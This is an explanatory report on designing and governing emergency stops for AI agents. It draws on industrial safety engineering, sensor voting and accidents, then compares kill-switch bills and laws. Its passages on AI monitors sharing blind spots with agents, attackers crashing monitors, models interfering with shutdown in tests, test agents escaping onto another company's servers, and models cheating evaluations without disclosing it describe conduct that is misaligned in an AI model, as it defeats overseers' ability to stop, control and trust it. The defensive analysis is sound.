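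The level applies to the whole chain. If the sensors fail one time in 1,000, the logic solver one time in 10,000 and the valve one time in 50, the stop fails about one time in 47, and better sensors would hardly help. Likewise, an AI monitor that catches 99.9 per cent of attacks does not make the stop reliable if the command that cuts off the agent fails one time in 50.

### Voting between sensors

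A plant can fit several sensors and use a voting rule to decide when to stop. Under a *one-out-of-two* rule, either sensor can trip the stop. Under a *two-out-of-three* rule, the stop trips when at least two of the three sensors signal it. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives formulas for both kinds of error, failing to stop when needed and stopping needlessly.

Suppose each sensor has a 0.02 chance per year of failing without anyone noticing, and would then not respond to real danger. Staff test the sensors once a year and repair any that have failed. A sensor that fails at a random moment stays broken for six months on average, so the chance that a given sensor is broken when danger comes is 0.02 × ½, or 0.01.

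If either of two sensors can trip the stop, the stop fails only when both are broken. After a fraction *t* of the year, the chance of that is (0.02 × *t*)², which averages 0.0004 ÷ 3, or about 0.00013, over the year. This is a third more than 0.01 × 0.01, because both sensors have gone untested for the same length of time. A two-out-of-three system fails if any two sensors are broken. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is three times as high, or about 0.0004.

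False trips follow the opposite pattern. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and a repair takes 24 hours. With two sensors, either of which can trip the stop, false trips double to 0.2 a year. With two-out-of-three voting, a false trip requires a second sensor to raise a false alarm while the first is under repair. This happens about 0.00016 times a year (3 × 0.1 × (2 × 0.1 ÷ 365)).

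| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.2 |
| Two out of two | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.00016 |

Ye's general formulas cover any system that trips when *M* of its *N* sensors agree. If λ is the rate of hidden failures, *T* the time between tests, *s* the rate of false alarms and *R* the repair time, then

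chance of failing = *N*! / ((*M* − 1)! × (*N* − *M* + 2)!) × (λ*T*)^(*N* − *M* + 1)

false trips = *N*! / ((*M* − 1)! × (*N* − *M*)!) × *s*^*M* × *R*^(*M* − 1)

Two-out-of-three voting is attractive because it keeps both errors low. But the figure for false trips assumes that a failed sensor is repaired within 24 hours. If a sensor is stuck on "danger" and nobody fixes it, either of the other two can trip the stop alone, and false trips go back to 0.2 a year.

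### What the sensors have in common

These figures assume the sensors fail independently. In practice one cause can disable them all, such as a technician calibrating every sensor wrongly. Engineers call this a *common cause failure*, and the current edition of IEC 61511 has a clause on preventing it. The usual model assumes that a fixed share of each sensor's failures, written β, affects all the sensors at once.

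If β is 5 per cent, shared failures add 0.05 × 0.02 × ½, or 0.0005, to the chance of failing. That is more than the 0.0004 calculated for two-out-of-three voting without them. The total is about 0.00086, because the independent part shrinks slightly. One sensor is still nearly 12 times as likely to fail as the three together, compared with 25 times without shared failures. Adding more sensors can't bring the total below 0.0005. A β of 5 per cent would also raise false trips from 0.00016 a year to about 0.005, although Ye notes that β may differ for the two kinds of failure.

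Testing more often reduces shared failures, because staff find them sooner. A single sensor tested every month has a 0.0008 chance of failing when needed, about the same as three sensors tested once a year. Using different types of sensor also helps. Norwegian offshore rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment, and companies usually pair an electronic shutdown with a mechanical valve that the pressure pushes open.

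#### Monitors built on the same model

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Three copies of one model that vote on whether an agent is misbehaving will mostly make the same mistakes. If β, the share of failures that the copies have in common, is 50 per cent, two-out-of-three voting only halves the chance of failure, from 0.01 for a single sensor to 0.005. If β is 100 per cent, voting is no more reliable than a single sensor.

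A monitor can also share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 forged invoices, of which 100 fool the agent and 50 fool the monitor. If the two make mistakes independently, about five invoices get past both. But if they run on the same model, and 45 of the invoices the monitor misses also fool the agent, then 45 get past both. The monitor's catch rate is 95 per cent in either case, so its makers should also measure how many of the agent's mistakes it catches.

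Building the monitor on another company's model probably helps, though models trained on similar text may share blind spots. The limit of £10,000 an hour, which corresponds to the mechanical valve, is a cruder check, but it only adds up money, so no wording in an invoice can get a payment past it.

The failure rates above describe parts that break at random, so they apply reasonably well to a crashed server or an expired login, but not to an attacker who keeps trying until something works. A monitor that misses 1 per cent of ordinary attacks may miss every attack that uses a newly discovered trick, and voting among similar monitors won't prevent this.

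### How stops decay

Even a well-designed stop gets worse unless people look after it. Official accident investigations describe several ways in which this happens.

#### A bypassed interlock

On 28 August 2008 a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers and injuring eight. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2011) named the deliberate override of an interlock as a principal cause. The interlock kept residue containing the pesticide methomyl out of the vessel until workers had filled the vessel with clean solvent and heated it. That night the workers forgot to add the solvent, a mistake the interlock would have caught. The methomyl began to react, and nobody could stop it.

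The CSB's chairman told Congress that the operators had to bypass the interlock to get the process going because the vessel's heater was inadequate. Managers and engineers had long known about this. Each earlier start that ended safely had probably made the next bypass seem more normal. Stricter discipline might have helped, but the plant also needed a better heater. If the finance team has to lift the invoice agent's limit at the end of every month, the limit is wrong or the company needs another way to pay its month-end bills.

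False trips also tempt operators to bypass a stop, and Ye notes that each false trip requires another restart, which creates more chances for human error. So a stop that trips too easily can make a plant less safe as well as less productive.

#### Tests that left a switch disabled

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured and the fire lasted five days. *Buncefield*, the report by the British regulators responsible for major accident hazards, traces the overflow to two failures.

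The tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank was still filling. Three alarms, set at different levels, all depended on that gauge, so none sounded. An independent switch above them should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it failed too. The switch had a test lever and a padlock to hold the lever in its working position after tests. The installers thought the padlock was only there to deter tampering and left it off. After periodic tests, the unlocked lever could stay in, or drop into, a position that disabled the switch.

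Petrol began to spill at 5:37, about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. The gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called in the contractor, but they did not always log the fault, and nobody found the cause.

The control room screen also showed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and the contractor had never tested the button. A single test that followed the signal from the button to a valve would have revealed the problem. Knight Capital's trading limit was similarly unconnected.

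Testing a stop only as a whole can hide a fault in one of its parts. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which should have sealed the well in 2010, had two identical control units in case one failed. Investigators found two wiring errors and two failed backup batteries in its controls, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. Control Global's *Massive Oil Spills* reports that the companies had tested the device as a whole, and that testing its safety systems separately would probably have revealed the faulty wiring and a dead battery.

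A one-out-of-two system passes a test of the whole as long as either half works, so a failed half can go unnoticed unless someone tests each half separately. In the earlier example, a failed half raises the system's chance of failing from 0.00013 to 0.01.

#### 3,712 alarms

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024), the control room had received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire. People can respond to no more than about ten alarms in ten minutes, according to the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA, 2024). The refinery averaged about 50 every ten minutes and peaked at 281. The alarms delayed the operators and led them to make mistakes, and the refinery did not shut down the process in time.

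Several units were in real trouble that day, so many of these alarms were probably true. Operators can therefore be overwhelmed in an emergency even when false alarms are rare, because one fault can set off hundreds of alarms. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery now tracks alarm floods daily and monthly, and reviews each case where a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

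An AI company could have the same problem. If a monitor had sent one alert for each action that OpenAI's agents took against Hugging Face on 11 July, it would have sent about 53 every ten minutes, all day. A monitor therefore has to group related alerts.

### Fewer reactor shutdowns

US nuclear reactors shut down automatically much less often in 2008 than in 1996. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FY2005 Long-Term Industry Trend Results* gives an average of 0.80 automatic shutdowns per reactor in fiscal year 1996 and 0.47 in 2005. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* gives 0.29 for 2008. The average rose back to 0.75 in 2003 before falling again.

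Reactor shutdowns probably fell because equipment and maintenance improved. Reported safety system failures also fell, from 2.89 per plant in 1996 to 0.96 in 2005, according to the NRC. This makes it less likely that operators reduced shutdowns just by raising trip points, which would have made the reactors less safe.

Later figures measure different things. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) lists 46 events that led to an unplanned shutdown in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. These include manual shutdowns, and one shutdown can appear in more than one category. In a fleet of a little over 90 reactors, that is still fewer than one event a year for every two reactors. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on the private website NukeWorker, lists 779 shutdowns since 2011, with a peak of 69 in 2013. Operators started 315 of them, about 40 per cent, so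 trained people still play an important part in stopping reactors, even in a heavily automated industry.

Two features of the industry probably explain much of the improvement. Needless shutdowns are expensive, since reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power over the past five years, according to NukeWorker. Plants also report their unplanned shutdowns to the regulator. Johnson and Ma describe how engineers read each report and record what started the sequence of events and whether the shutdown was automatic or manual. AI companies also have a financial reason to avoid false stops, which lose them customers, but they have no shared record of stops to learn from.

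### Malware in the safety controllers

In 2017 intruders broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, now known as Triton, on the computer that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers. The malware could rewrite the controllers' instructions. This would have let the intruders disable the emergency stop and then cause an accident through the ordinary control system, though nobody has established that this was their plan.

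The controllers' fail-safe design exposed the attack. Each controller had three processors that checked one another, and when the malware caused a mismatch between them, the controllers shut the plant down. FireEye, the security company that investigated, made the attack public that December.

Three processors protect against a broken processor, but all three run the same program, so an intruder who changes it correctly changes all three votes. Keeping intruders away from the controllers would have been better protection, but the plant had connected them to a computer that someone could reach from outside. A physical key also had to be in a particular position before anyone could reprogram the controllers, and someone had left it there. The safety system had its own sensors and logic, but an attacker on the network could reach both it and the control system.

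### Testing an AI stop

A company can apply these methods to the stop for an AI agent, starting by listing everything the agent and its stop share, such as a model, server, login or network. It can then ask what happens to the stop if each one fails or comes under the agent's control. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI's agents could have deleted a stop program on the machine they took over on 19 July.

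The stop's settings need the same protection as the stop. If the invoice agent's login can also change the £10,000 limit, the agent could raise its own limit. Raising the limit should require a second person, and any increase should expire automatically so that a temporary bypass does not become permanent.

#### When the monitor fails

The company also has to decide what happens to payments if the monitor crashes. In a fail-safe design they stop, because the program between the agent and the bank lets payments through only while it keeps receiving all-clear messages from the monitor, perhaps one a minute.

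This design causes more false stops, which may cost more than the losses they prevent if attacks come at random times. Suppose the monitor crashes 12 times a year for two hours each time, and each halt costs £300. Stopping payments during every crash would cost £3,600 a year. Suppose also that one attack a year would cost £15,000 if nothing stopped it. If it comes at a random time, it has a 1.2 per cent chance of falling within those 24 hours out of 2,000 working hours, so letting payments continue would cost an average of about £180 a year.

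But an attacker who can crash the monitor, perhaps by sending it a malformed invoice, will strike while it is down. If the chance that the attacker can crash it is more than about 23 per cent, stopping payments during a crash costs less than letting them continue. Fewer crashes would reduce the cost of stopping payments further, so the company might do best to run a second monitor on a different server as well.

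A monitor can also keep running but give wrong readings, as the fuel gauge at Buncefield did. Later versions of that gauging system could raise an alarm when the reading was inconsistent with the amount of fuel flowing in. The invoice company could compare the monitor's total with the bank's record every few minutes and treat any mismatch as a fault.

#### Drills

On 27 February 2026, according to Perez, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past a marked stop button for more than 20 minutes without pressing it, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

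A drill therefore has to include the people who respond to the stop. Somebody sends a harmless test invoice that should trip the limit, without telling the finance team, and sometimes does so at night or during a holiday. The test succeeds only if the invoice stays unpaid, the right person responds and the bank cancels the held payments. Afterwards, someone has to check that the stop is switched on again, because the Buncefield switch failed after tests left it disabled. Norwegian offshore rules require staff to know which safeguards are out of service and to make up for them.

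Drills can also show roughly how reliable a stop is. If a stop works in all of *n* realistic trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of failing is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than one time in 10, the minimum for level 1, takes about 30 successful trials in a row, and showing that it fails less than one time in 100 takes about 300. A program can run 300 tests of an automatic limit overnight, but no company will hold 300 drills that wake its finance manager. The automatic part of an AI stop can therefore earn a high rating from tests, while the human part will probably remain at level 1 or below.

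#### Measuring the stop when the system is busy

A stop that takes two seconds under light load may take much longer in an emergency. Suppose the command to cancel the agent's login joins the same queue as the agent's own requests, and the server handles 20 requests a second. If a runaway agent has 6,000 requests waiting, the command takes five minutes to reach the front. Emergencies also brought delays at Knight Capital, whose screens lagged in heavy trading, and at Waymo, whose remote staff could not keep up during the San Francisco power cut.

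The test should therefore flood the system with traffic and measure the time from when the signal crosses the trip point until the last payment has stopped. The slowest run matters more than the average, and it should fit within half the process safety time. If it doesn't, giving the stop command its own connection may shorten the delay more than a faster monitor would. Testers should also check whether a monitor that falls behind lets requests through unexamined, as software often does to avoid keeping users waiting.

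### What AI companies have shown

The clearest evidence of how well AI companies can stop their models comes from real emergencies in 2026. Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June worked, at least for models running on servers the company could control. It had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios headline cited by Perez. A drill might have revealed before the emergency that the company could not cut off only foreign nationals.

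Only unannounced drills or another emergency will show whether OpenAI's staff can meet their new limit of about an hour at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have described in most detail, of Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's new monitoring, cover detection but not the shutdown that should follow. They do not show how long it takes to cancel every login that an agent has collected, or whether cancelling them still works after the agent has taken over a server. The companies may rehearse this privately, and they have some reason to keep the details from attackers, but they could still publish how often they hold drills, how many succeed and how long the slowest takes.

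The law rarely requires a stop, let alone a tested one. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it, along with fallbacks that do not rely on AI in case the stop fails.

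## Deciding who may order a stop, and on what evidence

Suppose every part of the invoice agent's emergency stop works. On a Friday evening, while the finance manager is on a plane, a clerk notices that two suppliers have given the same new bank account. The clerk could stop the agent in seconds, but nobody has said whether a clerk may do that, how sure the clerk has to be, or who will answer for the late payments if both suppliers are honest. Without that guidance, many people would send an email and leave the agent running.

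### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a working switch settles what people can stop, at which point, and with what side effects, but not who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, or whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists.

The company can answer the first three questions for the invoice agent in a short policy. Anyone in the finance team may block payments, one unexplained bank account is reason enough, and a block at worst delays some payments to suppliers. The fourth question is easier to overlook. A supplier who phones to ask where its money is knows something the monitor has missed, but staff can't act on the call if they may respond only to the monitor's alarms. Perez finds this gap in almost every AI law, because the information that can lead to a stop comes from the company the law regulates.

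### People who had the power and did not use it

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The button stops the steps at once, anybody may press it, and the danger is usually obvious without expertise. Yet in the fatal accident near Boston in February 2026, riders passing on the parallel staircase early in the morning did not press the button. Two of them pulled at the man briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about 20 minutes. Some people were evidently willing to help, but either did not think of the button or did not feel entitled to press it.

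One death is weak evidence of how bystanders generally behave. Perez cites research on filmed public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases. Still, a rule that lets everybody act doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for acting.

Airline pilots are responsible for calling off unsafe landings, and they have training and a written rule for doing so. An approach is *unstable* if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high when it passes a set height, often 1,000 feet (300 metres). Airlines generally require the crew to abandon an unstable approach, climb away and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit body that studies aviation accidents, estimated in 2017 that crews abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

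Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, so pilots come to believe they can safely ignore the rule to abandon them. If a second attempt costs £5,000 and a runway accident costs £300 million, abandoning the landing is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of an accident by more than 1 in 60,000. No pilot can sense a risk that small, and a second attempt has risks of its own. The pilot also has to admit in front of a colleague that the approach has gone wrong.

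The OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June were in a similar position, since odd activity is normal in such tests. Many airlines let either pilot call for a second landing attempt, and the pilot at the controls must comply. An AI company could copy this by giving the power to stop a test to someone who did not design it and does not need its results.

### The June 2026 suspension

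The US government had not settled any of Perez's questions before it stopped two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, everybody lost access.

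Officials therefore stopped far more than they had ordered. Export law exists to keep technology from foreigners, so it was an odd tool for a flaw that American users could also exploit. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the use of export law as awkward. An executive order of 2 June had given AI security tasks to several senior officials, but Perez found that the order gave nobody the power to halt a model and that none of those officials took part in the stop.

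#### The disputed evidence

The Amazon researchers whose report led to the order had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all already available, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

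If that is right, the suspension prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic chose the tests and had a strong interest in this conclusion, and officials may have worried that the same trick would work on something more dangerous. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre have examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are extraordinarily strong, but they gave that opinion only after the stop. The directive was still unpublished, and its legal basis unstated, when Perez wrote in October.

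Amazon, Anthropic and the government's testers all had relevant knowledge, but no rule determined whose should prevail or how much evidence was enough. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale that would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two. A scale like this could give officials a trigger for ordering a stop, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and companies should not be the only ones to decide when the government may stop them.

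#### Restoration, and a quieter stop

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with the new classifier, which Anthropic had trained with the government's help.

OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer, at the government's request and under protest. The delay rested on voluntary agreements. A government can evidently get a stop without the formal power to order one, and the company then has no order to appeal.

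### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would replace such improvisation with a defined power. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

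The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a *covered incident* has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
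- a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the first kind requires serious harm. The others are precursors, so once one had happened, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

#### What the definition covers and leaves out

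The last kind is broad if read literally. It would include a shopping assistant that steers customers towards more expensive goods because this raises its ratings, since the assistant is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The Secretary would not have to issue an order, and any order would have to be proportionate, so the bill relies on officials' judgment to exclude such cases. It sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding.

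Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the June suspension and the break-in at Hugging Face, but its text fits neither well. In June a person got round Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had killed nobody and concealed nothing, so the Secretary would have struggled to find a covered incident. The definition also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could reply that the agents had left the test once they reached another company's servers, but the legal dispute could last longer than the attack did.

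The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because companies might look less hard for dangerous behaviour in tests if each discovery could bring a government order. But much of the evidence comes from tests. Perez cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably disclosed it.

The draft bill that Lieu's office published is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The common criticism that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), is therefore wrong. The timing may also explain why the text deals so poorly with an escape from a test.

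#### Reports, appeals and fines

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. The 15 days give the company time to write a useful account, but the government would need a much quicker warning to order a stop in time to help.

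A company that disagrees with an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey while it waits. The Secretary has five days to answer, and an unanswered request counts as refused. The company can also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the text sets no deadline for the court's ruling. If a stop costs customers $10 million a day, a mistaken order could cost them $70 million in the seven days before the company gets its first answer.

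The bill sets fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for breaking its other rules. For a company that brings in $500 million a year from its model, the bottom of the bill's range, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue. But a company that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, so obeying an order could cost it more than the fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to step in, which is probably the stronger threat.

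Another clause excuses a "technical defect" that leads to a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown system fails during an emergency might argue that the failure was such a defect.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth most senior post, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

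### How other laws and bills divide the power

The table compares the main laws and proposals. H.R. 9917 is the Kill Switch Act, and H.R. 9925 is the FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill on oversight of advanced AI.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Who decides | Review and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Appeal afterwards, while the order stands; fines up to $20 million a day |
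| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked from quick passage in the Senate on 16 September | The company's own judgement | The company that made the AI | No official order to appeal against |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from a company's actions | Commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict development | Civil or criminal penalties for not complying |
| California's proposal, which followed an order of September 2026 | Needs legislation | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | State officials | Takes effect at once; the developer can ask a court to suspend it |
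| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | In law; the start date is discussed below | Reason to consider that a high-risk system presents a risk | The organisation using the system | The user informs the provider and the regulator |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | In law, from August 2026 | A regulator finds that a risky system breaks the Act | National regulator | The operator gets at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw it |
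| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency | The recipient has to comply unless it has good cause |
| China's rules on generative AI (2023) and human-like AI (2026) | In force | Illegal content, a major security threat, or a refusal to correct a fault | The provider first, then regulators | Regulators usually order corrections before suspending a service |

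#### The United States and California

Two of the American bills differ on who may order a stop. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the country to have a kill switch and let the company decide when to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill and that Senator Rand Paul objected. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the government would decide under the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that one of that act's sponsors hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

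Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement for California in 2024, a decision that Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) contrasts with his order of 18 September. The order told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026); it did not create one. The agencies' report recommends a state power to halt a model, using the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January if they do not, according to Newsroom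 America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That might leave a state's power to order a shutdown intact while cutting off the information officials would need to use it. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective.

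#### Europe and Asia

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can halt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26 requires the organisation using a risky system to suspend it. Perez points out that no public authority may press that button, and that the organisation judges the risk against the provider's instructions. A hospital can't inspect the model behind its software, so it may have no reason for concern until something goes wrong.

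Both articles were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until December 2027 for most such systems and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 79 is not part of that proposal, but regulators can find few breaches until the duties apply. The Commission has a separate power, under Article 93, to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it.

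Korean law gives public authorities the broadest power, since any agency head can require developers, providers and even users to carry out an emergency shutdown. Perez doubts that this would work, because no agency has the lead and none has staff or procedures for it. Vietnam's regulators can require a suspension after a serious incident. China's older rules mainly concern illegal content, but its 2026 rules on chatbots that imitate people require providers to limit or stop the service itself when they discover a major security threat. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

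Perez found a binding stop requirement in seven instruments, but only the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws apply it to a system in operation. The only American law among the seven, California's, requires a provider to withdraw a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The voluntary accord on superintelligence that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September recommends audits and internal controls but does not mention halting a system.

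### Company or government

A company knows its own model and controls it directly, so it can act within minutes. Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because even a company-held switch could become a burden everywhere, and he asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act largely avoids that problem, because such a tool would rarely reach the Act's thresholds. The tool would still stop working if the large model it runs on were stopped.

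Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argued in comments to Reason against a federal power to order a stop. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the power quickly against a cyber intrusion, and more likely that officials would misuse it. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as enough, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety".

He is partly right about speed. Officials got two models withdrawn within hours in June. In July, though, nobody knew for a week whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and officials cannot order a stop without knowing whom to order. The fear of misuse is reasonable too, but the June directive came without any kill-switch law, and Anthropic had no defined incident to dispute and no set procedure for appeal. A statute that defined incidents and set an appeal procedure would protect a company better than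 the present arrangement. The third argument is the weakest, because the leading developers' own safety frameworks do not provide for halting a running model, so a legal minimum could do little to lower their standards.

The argument for letting governments order a stop is that a company loses money by stopping, while other people bear much of the harm if it doesn't. California's proposal would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain a system, according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. An order can deal with a developer that will not act, but it won't make an incapable developer any more able to.

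For those cases Perez wants a power to give orders to the companies around the developer, such as cloud providers, the gateways that carry an agent's requests, and the sites that host models. No law in force reaches them. The companies that joined to contain the Conficker computer worm in 2008 had to rely on goodwill, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

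One party can decide on a stop and another can carry it out, so the choice is less stark than the two American bills suggest. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the developer would carry out the order under that act, and Homeland Security would have no switch of its own. An attacker would therefore have no single government switch to take over. Attackers could still forge an order, for example to shut down a rival's service on its busiest day, so Perez wants the recipient to verify the sender's identity and authority by means the agent cannot interfere with.

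### Whose knowledge counts

Hugging Face was the first to know about the July attack and had no way to make anyone stop the agents. Most of the laws in the table still wouldn't give it one. Under the EU's Act, a person who complains to a regulator is entitled only to have the complaint taken into account.

The officials who do receive information often lack the power to act on it. In California, and in New York from 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Perez notes that neither law tells the recipient what to do with the report. California's recommendations would shorten the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and the new shutdown power would let the state act on what it learns.

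Independent auditors could supply evidence from neither the company nor the government, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's advisers suggest that officials assign auditors instead, and that legal protection for whistleblowers be extended to contractors and former employees, who may be freer to speak.

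Evidence from inside the company may also become less trustworthy as models improve. Anthropic's scaling policy warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments while also being able to hide evidence. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence for that situation, but Perez considers these a poor defence against a system that can falsify the evidence. A second source that the model cannot reach, such as Hugging Face's logs, would be a better defence.

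### Fixed triggers or judgement

A law can specify exactly what must happen before a stop, or it can leave the decision to an official's judgment. The Kill Switch Act includes thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million, which anyone can check, while the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" depends on someone's opinion.

Fixed triggers protect companies from officials with a grudge, and officials from pressure not to act. But they only cover dangers that someone has thought of in advance. Someone drafting a list of triggers in early July 2026 would probably not have included a thousand test agents organising themselves on a message board. An official with discretion can respond to surprises, but may hesitate, as pilots do.

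A law could combine the two by requiring an official to respond to a listed event within a day, either by ordering a stop or by publishing the reasons for not ordering one. The official would keep the final judgement but would have to sign any decision not to act. The renewable chip licences that Perez discusses go further, because a halt would follow if the official hesitated. Halting by default would be dangerous for a hospital's systems and more acceptable for an experimental training run.

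### Review before or after

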